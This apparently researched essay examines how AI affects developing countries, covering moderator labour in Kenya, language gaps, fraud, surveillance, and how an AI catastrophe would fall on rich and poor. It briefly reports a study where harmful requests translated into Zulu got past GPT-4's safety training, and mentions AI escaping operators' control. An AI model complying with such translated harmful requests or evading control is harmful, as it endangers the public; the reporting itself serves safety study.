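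*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), another IMF paper, models a rich country and a poor one that differ only in productivity, with "robots" that can replace workers. Because wages are higher in the rich country, companies there use more robots from the start, so they gain more when robots improve. The higher returns then draw investment out of the poor country, whose output falls temporarily. In a second version, robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper on world markets, so a country that relies on exporting them can become permanently poorer.

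This model predicts outright loss if machines can closely substitute for workers and money moves freely between countries. Both assumptions are strong, and neither holds fully today. Robots that can do a garment worker's job for less than a Bangladeshi wage are not yet common, although the Center for Global Development cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 percent of Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2030. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on overall employment so far.

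Cheap automation would also lower the price of imports, such as the clothes a Malawian buys from an automated factory abroad. But Malawi would still have to export something to pay for them. Countries with copper or oil would manage, as long as the people who control these resources share the proceeds. Countries that had hoped to sell labour would find it harder to pay for imports.

For the poorest countries, the loss might not show up in any statistic. Malawi has few factory jobs for automation to replace, but it could lose the chance to follow Bangladesh, which was once about as poor and now has a large garment industry. Unemployment figures don't count jobs in factories that were never built, and Malawi's income could keep rising slowly even so.

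### Exclusion without replacement

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that poor people could lose out well before machines take over their work. In their view, as AI takes over decisions about loans, insurance, supply contracts and public programmes, it will favour people whose identity and transactions it can check. A market trader who deals in cash has no record for it to check, so the system turns down her loan application, even though her stall may be as useful to her neighbours as ever. Without the loan, she can't build up a record of repayment, and the next system turns her down too.

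They sketch three futures. In the best, expert advice becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where somebody is born. In the worst, the AI economy uses the Global South's land and minerals but doesn't need its labour or markets. They think the most plausible outcome is a more extreme version of the present, in which well-connected people in poor countries stay part of the world economy while the poorest drop out of it. A national average could then rise even as the poorest people became worse off.

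The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, and some current developments count against it. Mobile payments have given many informal traders in Kenya a financial record for the first time, and AI that can read a handwritten ledger might make cash businesses easier to assess. Lenders also have a reason to find good borrowers whom their competitors miss. Researchers could test whether AI makes the trader more or less visible to lenders by comparing who gets loans before and after a bank adopts it.

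Even in the worst future, being left out of the AI economy would not by itself make people poorer than they are now. A village left out could still grow its food and trade with its neighbours. It would become poorer if it depended on exports, aid or wages sent home from abroad and lost that income, or if someone who no longer needed the villagers' labour took their land.

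## Harms that developing countries bear now

AI has already made some people in developing countries worse off, whereas a village it has not reached may be no poorer than before. A harm that is no worse than in rich countries adds little to the complaint about inequality. Making frontier AI safer will probably not help with harms that come from older systems.

### Labelling data and moderating content

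AI systems learn partly from examples that people have labelled. A worker might outline pedestrians in photographs or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Content moderators do related work for social networks, deciding whether to take down posts that users or software have flagged. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Technology companies usually hire these workers through contractors, often in low-wage countries.

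*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair et al., 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker paid $250 a month for 50-hour weeks earns a little over a dollar an hour. Eighty-nine had seen graphic material and 60 saw it every day, but those who saw more of it did not earn more.

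The researchers found these people through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, which may attract people with grievances. Many Kenyans also work informally and may earn much less than the national average. Sama, the contractor at the centre of the Kenyan disputes, has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Pay at that level could still be below the national average.

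Three Sama employees complained that they got $2 an hour when business partners had proposed $12, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. This comparison comes up often, but it is weaker evidence. A client's hourly rate normally has to cover offices, managers and profit as well as wages, so the $10 difference is not all money withheld from workers.

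The best comparison of psychological injury between richer and poorer countries comes from Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*. They gave the same questionnaires to moderators in Seattle and to moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines:

| | Four developing countries | Seattle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderators | 166 | 19 |
| Hours a day on distressing material | 3.0 | 4.7 |
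| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% |
| Yearly pay | 79% earned $30,000 or less | 58% earned $90,000 or more |

The rates of PTSD look almost identical, but with only 19 people in Seattle, the true rate among moderators there could be anywhere from about one in eight to about half. The questionnaire results may also be too high. Trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of the 19, where the questionnaire had suggested five. They did find current mood disorders about eight times as often among the moderators as among 26 people who labelled harmless data or worked in technical support. Nobody interviewed the moderators in the other four countries. Of the 90 in that group who reported a trauma that met the clinical definition, 47.8 percent probably had PTSD, though Gauthier and colleagues at one point describe this as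 about half of the whole group.

Companies send most moderation work abroad. The work may be no more damaging to a moderator in Manila than to one in Seattle, but the moderator in Manila probably earns much less for taking the same risk.

Much of this harm comes from moderating social media, which began long before ChatGPT, but some comes from frontier AI. Fifty-one of the Kenyan workers said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though some may have meant that they worked on its data through a contractor. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had paid Sama to have Kenyans label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, to train ChatGPT to avoid such material. Frontier developers also use red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that the company can fix the fault. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares their distress to that of moderators, though red-teamers have to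 think up the disturbing material themselves.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued the contractor Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in May 2022. He alleges poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. About 185 more moderators sued in 2023 after Sama sacked them. They say Majorel, which took over the work, then blacklisted them. Meta replied that it was not their employer and could not be sued in Kenya. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence in September 2024, but it also overturned an order to keep paying the moderators until the case ended, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

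More than four years after Motaung sued, the courts still had not decided whether the allegations were true. A judge was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case* (2026). The April order described in allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* only required a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination, though the headline suggests that the workers won. The larger case came before the labour court again on 19 October, and the claims had still not been proven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

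The moderators want $1.6 billion, or around $8 million each, but this amount is a poor guide to the size of their injuries. Thirty other former moderators sued in August 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. American moderators have done better, as Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle their suit, less than two years after it began.

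In August 2026 Kenya's parliament approved amendments that make contractors such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the change in effect frees Meta and other foreign clients from responsibility. Kenya's president, William Ruto, had told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that "we changed the law" and that nobody could take them to court again, but the amendments do not give Sama that protection.

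*Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law* (allAfrica, 2026) reports the government's argument that the law should recognise remote and outsourced workers as employees because the old Employment Act assumed people worked in a physical workplace. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports a radio interview in which labour leaders said the bill shields multinational companies. Both could be right, because a worker with a month's unpaid wages would at least know whom to sue, but one with a serious psychological injury may need more compensation than a contractor can pay. Meta would also have less reason to make the work safer. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026.

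### Jobs in call centres and outsourced services

In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a large contract. Associated Press did not report that software had taken over the work. The layoffs show why it is difficult for Kenya's government to press foreign clients to treat workers better. The clients can leave, and people who need the wages then lose them.

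India and the Philippines have far more to lose, since outsourced services employ millions of people there. Evidence that AI has already destroyed many of these jobs is mixed. The World Bank cites a steep fall in outsourced jobs, but the data come from a single freelancing platform. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, said in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI was the reason. His account may be unreliable, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

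Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The workers resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and novices improved most. This may be good for Filipino workers, but if the number of problems stays the same, 100 people can now do the work of 115. The data are from 2020 and 2021, when the software could only suggest answers to a person, and a system that handles the whole call would have a different effect.

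Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in IPS's *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* why poor countries may fare worse. They have plenty of workers and little capital, so they would benefit most from technology that makes use of labour. But rich countries develop most new technology and have no reason to develop that kind.

AI could automate a larger share of jobs in rich countries, so job losses are not clearly worse in the Philippines proportionally. But someone who loses a call-centre job in Manila is less likely to have unemployment benefits to live on than someone who loses a job in a rich country. Most of this harm is still to come, and it depends on frontier AI more than the other harms in this section do, because a better model can take over more of a call.

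### Languages with little online text

Speech recognition systems learn from recordings and transcripts, and chatbots learn from text, so both make more mistakes in languages where this material is scarce. The Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers 2026 report found that leading speech systems had error rates of less than 6 percent in English and more than 60 percent in Yoruba, a language that tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. Gulf News (2026), which reported these figures, also cited an estimate that more than 90 percent of the data used to train early language models came from English sources.

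An error rate of 60 percent may understate how much speech a system recognizes, because the usual measure counts a whole word as wrong if one letter or tone mark is wrong. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* can mean a husband, a hoe or a vehicle depending on the pitch, but a reader can often guess the right word from the sentence. Google Research's *WAXAL* cites a review of African speech research that recommends counting wrong characters instead for tonal languages. In tests of Bambara, a language of Mali, by UNICEF's *AI in Play* project, one system got 42 percent of words wrong but only 15 percent of characters.

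Local data then cut the Bambara word error rate to 22 percent by April 2026, so the gap can close. Google has helped produce more than 11,000 hours of recordings in 21 African languages, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa’s 2,000 languages* (2026). That averages about 520 hours per language. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours, mostly in English. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* finds that African languages still lag behind Indian ones as well as English, despite much more investment.

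A transcription error that would only be annoying in someone's notes is dangerous when a nurse is recording a dose. A company can also misunderstand a language when it enforces its own rules. In December 2025, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the removal of a Facebook comment that used the Kenyan political term "tugeges" because the term was not a slur in that context, according to Pulse Kenya's *From courtrooms to social media*.

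Safety training can fail in the same languages. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with about half of the harmful requests they translated into Zulu, but with fewer than one in a hundred of the same requests in English. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since then, so these rates may not apply to current models. But the finding shows that a company can test a model thoroughly in English and still miss serious safety failures in other languages.

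Speakers of small languages in rich countries have this problem too, but a Welsh speaker can nearly always switch to English, while many Bambara speakers have no such alternative. Frontier models have this weakness, but it predates them, and bigger models may well reduce it if developers collect the data.

### Fraud and fabricated media

AI lets fraudsters write fluently in languages they barely know, copy the voice of a victim's relative or change their own faces on video calls. Some of the people who run such frauds are coerced. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams, often targeting people in richer countries.

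These compounds existed before ChatGPT, and it is hard to say how much AI has added. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2024 that mentions of deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound) in online spaces used by criminals in Southeast Asia had risen by more than 600 percent. Someone who advertises a deepfake tool has not necessarily cheated anyone with it, so the figure does not show that fraud itself rose sevenfold, as journalists often imply.

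People in rich countries have more money for scammers to steal, but a smaller theft can do more damage to a poor person. A $250 loss would be a month's pay for many Kenyan data workers. Scammers can use frontier chatbots to write their messages, while cloning a voice takes much smaller models that anyone can download.

The gravest allegation about false posts in Africa concerns posts written by people and ranked by an older kind of AI. In October 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, of links to rebels in the country's civil war. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him. His son and two other petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that the algorithms that rank Facebook posts spread hatred during the war. According to Gathimba's (2026) opinion piece, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate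 Speech in Ethiopia*, the court was due on 12 November 2026 to hear arguments about new evidence.

Facebook's ranking system also ran in rich countries. Gathimba suggests it might be more dangerous in Ethiopia because decades of repression have stifled the press and people rely on Facebook for news. She also writes that local partners who reported dangerous posts found the company complacent. The court has not yet decided whether the algorithm contributed to the killing.

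### Surveillance and armed drones

Software that recognises faces or licence plates lets a few police officers follow many people. Pulse Kenya reports, without giving figures, that the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 is worried about expanding surveillance infrastructure in eastern Africa. Poor countries do not seem to use such systems more than rich ones. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he examined, and it was more common in advanced democracies than in autocracies. But someone whom the police watch unlawfully under a dictatorship is less likely than a Dane to stop them in court, and more likely to go to prison for attending a protest.

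Feldstein's count came three years before ChatGPT, so the surveillance it covered did not involve frontier AI. Newer models could make surveillance cheaper by reading and summarising what cameras and phone taps collect.

Armed drones have already killed people in Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, but a person usually chose the target. In a 2021 report, UN experts listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone among weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. They did not state that it was operating autonomously at the time or that it killed anyone, but their few lines about it are the source of the best-known claim that a drone hunted down and killed people without human control.

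IPS describes drones in Ukraine that can track and attack targets, and guns that use AI to spot them. Ukraine is poorer than most of Europe but isn't a poor country by the World Bank's classification. Poor countries suffer more from drones mainly because they have more wars. The AI involved is mostly small enough to run on the weapon itself, so limits on frontier models would do little to reduce this harm.

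### Power, water and minerals

Data centres can strain weak power grids, and many use fresh water for cooling. The poorest countries largely avoid these problems for now because they have so few data centres. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024, *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*). About 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022, for reasons other than data centres.

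Wilson and colleagues cite projections that the world's data centres will soon use about as much electricity as all of Africa, though this mostly reflects how little electricity Africa uses. The power goes mainly to data centres in the United States, followed by China, so data centres are more likely to raise electricity bills for Americans than for Malawians. Their carbon emissions, however, warm the whole planet, and poor countries have less money to adapt.

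That could change if more data centres move to poor countries. Effoduh and colleagues also see an opportunity, since a technology company could share the cost of a solar plant that powers both its data centre and the people living nearby. Whether residents gain or lose would then depend on the contract, and a poor government may have little bargaining power or negotiating expertise.

Demand for AI hardware adds to a mineral trade that helps fund a war in eastern Congo. The region supplies much of the world's tantalum, which electronics makers use in small components that store electric charge. The M23 rebel group captured the mining town of Rubaya in 2024, and UN experts estimated that it was making about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. AI accounts for only part of the demand for tantalum, which is also used in phones and cars. The same is true of cobalt, which campaigners often mention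 but which mostly goes into car and phone batteries. Few of these harms fall on rich countries. They began long before frontier AI, although building more data centres will add to them.

### What these harms show about catastrophe

The moderators and the mining towns fit a pattern in which AI companies leave people with little power to bear the harms of their products. One might infer that the same would happen in a catastrophe, but the pattern isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. If a quarter of moderators have PTSD, their working conditions should change, but that doesn't bear on the odds that an AI system will escape its operators' control.

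Most of these harms happened while the technology did roughly what its owners wanted. Facebook's ranking algorithm comes closest to an exception. Meta wanted people to spend time on its site, and if the petitioners are right, the algorithm kept them there by spreading hatred. This resembles, on a small scale, the feared scenario in which AI learns goals nobody intended. But Meta could have changed the algorithm or switched it off. Gathimba alleges that Meta held back from removing hateful posts to protect its engagement metrics. If so, Meta was unwilling to act, whereas in a loss of control people would want to stop the system but be unable to.

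The cases may still be evidence about how careful companies are. A company that ignored warnings from Ethiopia might also ignore warnings from its own safety researchers. But Meta's executives were in no danger from a mob in Ethiopia, while an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Executives should therefore be more careful about extinction than about moderators' health, though competition between companies could weaken this effect.

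Measures that reduce present harms may do nothing to prevent catastrophe, and vice versa. Better pay and counselling for workers in Nairobi would not make a model easier to shut down, and a more secure test environment would not help a Yoruba speaker whose phone cannot recognise her speech. Some safety work adds to present harms, because companies need people to read or invent disturbing material to make models safer. Testing models in Zulu or Hausa is one of the few measures that could help with both problems. It would protect people who use those languages now, and could stop someone from getting advice on a biological weapon by asking in a language the developer might otherwise overlook.

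## Whether an AI catastrophe would fall equally on rich and poor

People who worry about AI catastrophe often argue online that wealth, which protects people from other harms, would give no protection against an AI that has escaped human control. Some compare it to an all-out nuclear war, in which being rich would not help much. If they are right, everyone faces the same danger.

Human extinction would affect rich and poor countries equally. Most lesser catastrophes would hit some countries much harder than others, though poor countries would not always be hit hardest.

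### Extinction

If AI killed everyone, rich and poor people would be equally certain to die, including billionaires in bunkers. But the average Malawian would lose more years of life than the average Japanese person, because the median age is about 18 in Malawi and about 49 in Japan.

About 6.8 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people live in the Global South, if the term covers all low- and middle-income countries, including China. So about four in five of the people who died in an extinction would live there. This sounds as if extinction threatened the Global South in particular, but the share is high only because most people live there. Two invented disasters show the difference:

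| Disaster | Chance of death in the Global South | Chance of death elsewhere | Deaths in the Global South | Deaths elsewhere | Global South's share of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 6.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 82% |
| Invented disaster A | 2% | 0.5% | 136 million | 7.5 million | 95% |
| Invented disaster B | 1% | 2% | 68 million | 30 million | 69% |

If a disaster made people outside the Global South twice as likely to die as people in it, more than two-thirds of the dead would still be in the Global South, because most of the world's population lives there. The disaster would not be disproportionately bad for the Global South, however, because that would require its share of the deaths to be larger than its share of the population.

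The share of deaths in poor countries also depends on which countries count as poor. Less than a tenth of the world's people live in low-income countries, so less than a tenth of the deaths in an extinction would happen there. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible can reasonably care about the total, wherever the people live. An equal risk may still be unjust if one side gets most of the gains, but that is a separate question.

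### An engineered pandemic

Nobody is known to have released a pathogen designed with AI, so the best evidence comes from natural pandemics. In a 2006 *Lancet* paper, Christopher Murray and colleagues compared death records from the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold from place to place, and differences in income explained much of the variation. They estimated that a similar virus would have killed about 62 million people in 2004, 96 percent of them in developing countries. Those countries had roughly four-fifths of the world's population, so a person there would have been several times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

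COVID-19 had a less simple pattern. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021:

| Income group | Share of excess deaths | Approximate share of world population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 15% | 16% |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% |
| Low | 4% | 9% |

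India alone accounted for nearly a third of the WHO's estimated death toll from the COVID-19 pandemic, though its government disputed the figure. Low-income countries had less than half the deaths one would expect from their share of the world's population. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and those countries have few of them. Those countries also register few deaths, so the WHO had to estimate much of their toll from models.

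Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries late. Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, sent its first shipment, to Ghana, eleven weeks later, but supplies stayed small. At the start of 2022, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in high-income countries. Rich governments had bought much of the early supply, and India, which made many of COVAX's doses, held back exports in 2021 when cases surged at home.

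An engineered virus might kill children and young adults, as the 1918 influenza did. Low-income countries would then lose the protection that their young populations gave them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and would still have few doctors and a long wait for vaccines.

If an engineered virus spread around the world in weeks, nobody would have a vaccine at first, and survival would depend more on whether people could avoid one another. Savings and a job that can be done from home would help, but so would living in a village that grows its own food. A remote district with few visitors might also have more warning than London. On balance, poor countries would probably suffer more in most engineered pandemics, because their main advantage in 2020 came from a peculiarity of the COVID-19 virus.

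### A large cyberattack

Banks in many countries use the same software, rent space from the same cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) warns that AI makes it quicker and cheaper to find a flaw in a shared system, so an attacker could hit many banks at once. If customers could not make payments or lost trust in their banks, the banks might run short of cash and have to sell assets for whatever they could get. The warning followed Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when a non-expert was using it.

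Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, add that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than any new type of attack. Defenders also now have less time to respond. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, write that in more than 70 percent of reported cases so far in 2026, attackers exploited a flaw before the software's maker had any real chance to fix it. In 2021, the share was less than half that, and makers typically had close to 300 days to fix a flaw.

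The IMF thinks that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed" because they have less money for defence and attackers look for weak targets. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* dropped the "may" and stated that emerging economies *are* disproportionately exposed. The IMF gives no figures comparing countries, so its warning is a reasonable expectation, not a finding. Richer countries may also get the best defensive AI first.

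A country that depends less on computers has less to lose when they fail. A bank in Malawi may be easy to hack, but a Malawian who is paid in cash could still buy maize the day after an attack. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online. Georgieva reports that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income ones. She warns that poor countries will therefore struggle to adopt AI, but the same gap would also leave an attacker less to disable.

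The countries most at risk may be those between the richest and the poorest. Many Kenyans, for example, keep money on their phones and use M-PESA to pay for food and school fees. If M-PESA failed for a month, they would be in more trouble than people who still use cash, and Kenya has less money than Denmark for backup systems and emergency help.

An attack that shut down electricity and industry for a long time could also reduce harvests. Mörsdorf (2021), in *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled*, modelled yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after such a shutdown. In the model, yields fell by 10 to 30 percent in the first year, and by 34 to 43 percent once farmers had run out of fuel, fertiliser and other supplies. They fell most in industrialised regions and less in Africa, presumably because many African farmers already use little fertiliser and few machines. African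 cities would still suffer, because they import some of their food from the regions where yields fell most.

### A war that cuts food trade

A war over AI, or one that AI weapons made worse, would kill people in the countries fighting it, but the resulting hunger could also kill people far away.

When a country runs short of grain, it often restricts exports. Its customers then run short and restrict their own exports, and so on. *International crop trade networks* (2019) finds that many Asian and African countries are the most exposed to such cascades. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (Makowski and Ciais, 2023) modelled how Russia's war in Ukraine affected wheat supplies. In the countries with the largest losses, most of the loss came from these knock-on export restrictions.

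A nuclear war would also damage harvests. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) modelled a war between India and Pakistan that used less than 1 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. Burning cities would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight and cooling the world by 1.8°C for at least five years. The food model excluded India and Pakistan, so its results cover only countries that did not fight.

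Harvests fell most in the rich north, where cold weather does the most damage to crops. Maize production fell by about 17 percent in Europe and slightly more in the United States and Canada, and rice, which grows mainly nearer the equator, fell by only 3 percent worldwide. Trade then passed the shortage on. In the model, countries first used their reserves, which kept supplies close to normal for a year. By the fourth year, 132 of 153 countries had exhausted their reserves, and exporters kept what they grew. Supplies in that year had fallen by these amounts:

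| Country | Crop | Fall in supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somalia | Wheat | 92% |
| Rwanda | Wheat | 75% |
| Libya | Wheat | 69% |
| Niger | Wheat | 63% |
| Canada | Maize | 48% |
| Bangladesh | Wheat | 41% |
| Poland | Wheat | 33% |
| United States | Maize and wheat | Less than 3% |

In the model, the United States lost a large part of its harvest but still had almost as much grain as before, because it normally exports so much. But the percentages do not measure how hungry people would be. Libyans depend on bread, while Rwandans eat far more beans, bananas and potatoes than wheat, and much of Canada's maize goes to animals. Jägermeyr and colleagues assumed that countries could not replace one crop with another, and they did not estimate deaths.

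According to *Extinction of the human species*, one team of modellers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The first estimate assumes a much larger war than the one described above. India and Pakistan had about 1.4 billion people in 2010, the year the team used for its population figures. Even if all of them died, more than half a billion of the dead would be in countries that took no part in the war. Another team expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, and therefore less severe effects.

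The larger death tolls assume that food trade stops completely. In The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, members of the first team say that shortages would be especially bad in food-importing countries in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Some of these countries are rich. They could outbid poorer importers while some exporters were still selling, but their money wouldn't help once every exporter had banned sales.

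Some poor countries import relatively little. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) lists the ten countries with the lowest imports as a share of GDP. Sudan is lowest, at 1.1 percent, and the list also includes Nigeria at 16.9 percent and Ethiopia at 18.3 percent, close to the United States at 15.6 percent. These figures cover all imports, not only food, and a low figure can be a sign of hardship. Sudan is in a civil war, and many of its people are already starving.

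The online comparison with all-out nuclear war is only partly right, because where people lived would still matter a great deal in such a war. Wealth would do little for people in the northern countries where the cold would ruin most harvests, but Australia and New Zealand would fare much better.

### A financial crash after an AI boom

A crash could happen without AI doing anything dangerous, if investors stopped believing that AI companies will earn enough. Georgieva notes that an alarming incident with a frontier model could also shake their confidence. She describes circular deals in which companies that own data centres invest in AI developers, who spend the money on renting those data centres. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 such deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a developer failed to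 pay, its backers would lose a customer as well as their investment. Georgieva warns that losses could spread around the world, because investors in many countries own AI assets.

Most Malawians own no shares, so they would not bear the first losses. The effects would reach Malawi later, as foreign buyers ordered less tobacco and tea, relatives abroad sent less money home, and donors cut aid. Vamvakidis and Wu say that recent shocks have already left emerging and developing economies less able to absorb another. Denmark can borrow to pay unemployment benefits in a recession, but Malawi might have to cut spending on clinics.

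The 2008 financial crisis suggests that an AI catastrophe could kill more people in poor countries even if they lost less income, because many families there have no money to spare. In 2009 output fell by more than 3 percent in advanced economies, while sub-Saharan Africa's economy grew more slowly but did not shrink. Yet World Bank economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated that the crisis would cause between 28,000 and 50,000 additional infant deaths in the region that year.

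### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave odds for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the average answers for five of the 24 risks:

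| Risk | Chance of catastrophe as things are | Chance with precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 22% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world, so a large enough financial crash would qualify even if it killed no one directly. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths estimated only a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of one by 2030. The 24 risks also overlap,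 so their probabilities can't meaningfully be added together.

The experts rated the vulnerability of seven roles and 14 industries, so they didn't directly compare rich and poor countries. They considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, AI developers less so, and the companies that provide computing power and data only minimally vulnerable to most. Information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable industries. Agriculture was among the less vulnerable because it uses less AI.

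The experts were asked to consider both how much people depend on AI and how badly they would be hurt if something went wrong. Most people in the poorest countries live from farming. A farmer in Chad depends on AI very little, but he has no savings and may live a day's journey from a doctor. His low dependence would protect him from a failure of banking software but not from a pandemic.

The experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks, and gave the public little responsibility because it has little power to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers are the most vulnerable to a crash but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Airlines must meet safety standards and pay compensation when passengers die, but comparable rules for AI barely exist.

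## Who has a say over frontier AI

Like the public, the governments of poor countries have little power to reduce AI risk. They attend far more meetings about AI than they did in 2023, but none of those meetings can stop an American or Chinese company from training a model.

### The count of 118 countries

The best-known evidence that poor countries lack a say is a count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body picked seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries were parties to each:

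- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second summit (2024)

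Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were parties to all seven. Another 68 countries were parties to at least one, and 118 to none:

| UN regional group | Countries | Parties to none of the seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

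The seven countries that are party to all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could be party to all of them, because one is a G7 statement. The absence of 118 countries from all seven is more informative, though some may have chosen not to take part, since countries outside the OECD can sign up to its principles.

The count leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own work, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It doesn't treat a country as a party just because the African Union or the European Union is one. It also doesn't measure power. Italy has a perfect score though it builds no frontier models, while China, which does build them, scores lower.

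### The objection that leading countries naturally act first

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings commentary on a leaked draft of the advisory body's report, Kerry (2024) was not persuaded by the count. He argued that the G7 countries took the lead because AI has advanced most there, which gives them the most pressing need to act and the resources to do so. He also argued that small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than 193 governments with very different interests. He added that the count leaves out indirect participation. For example, the G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits, and 19 countries that he assigns to the Global South had joined at least one of several groups working on AI.

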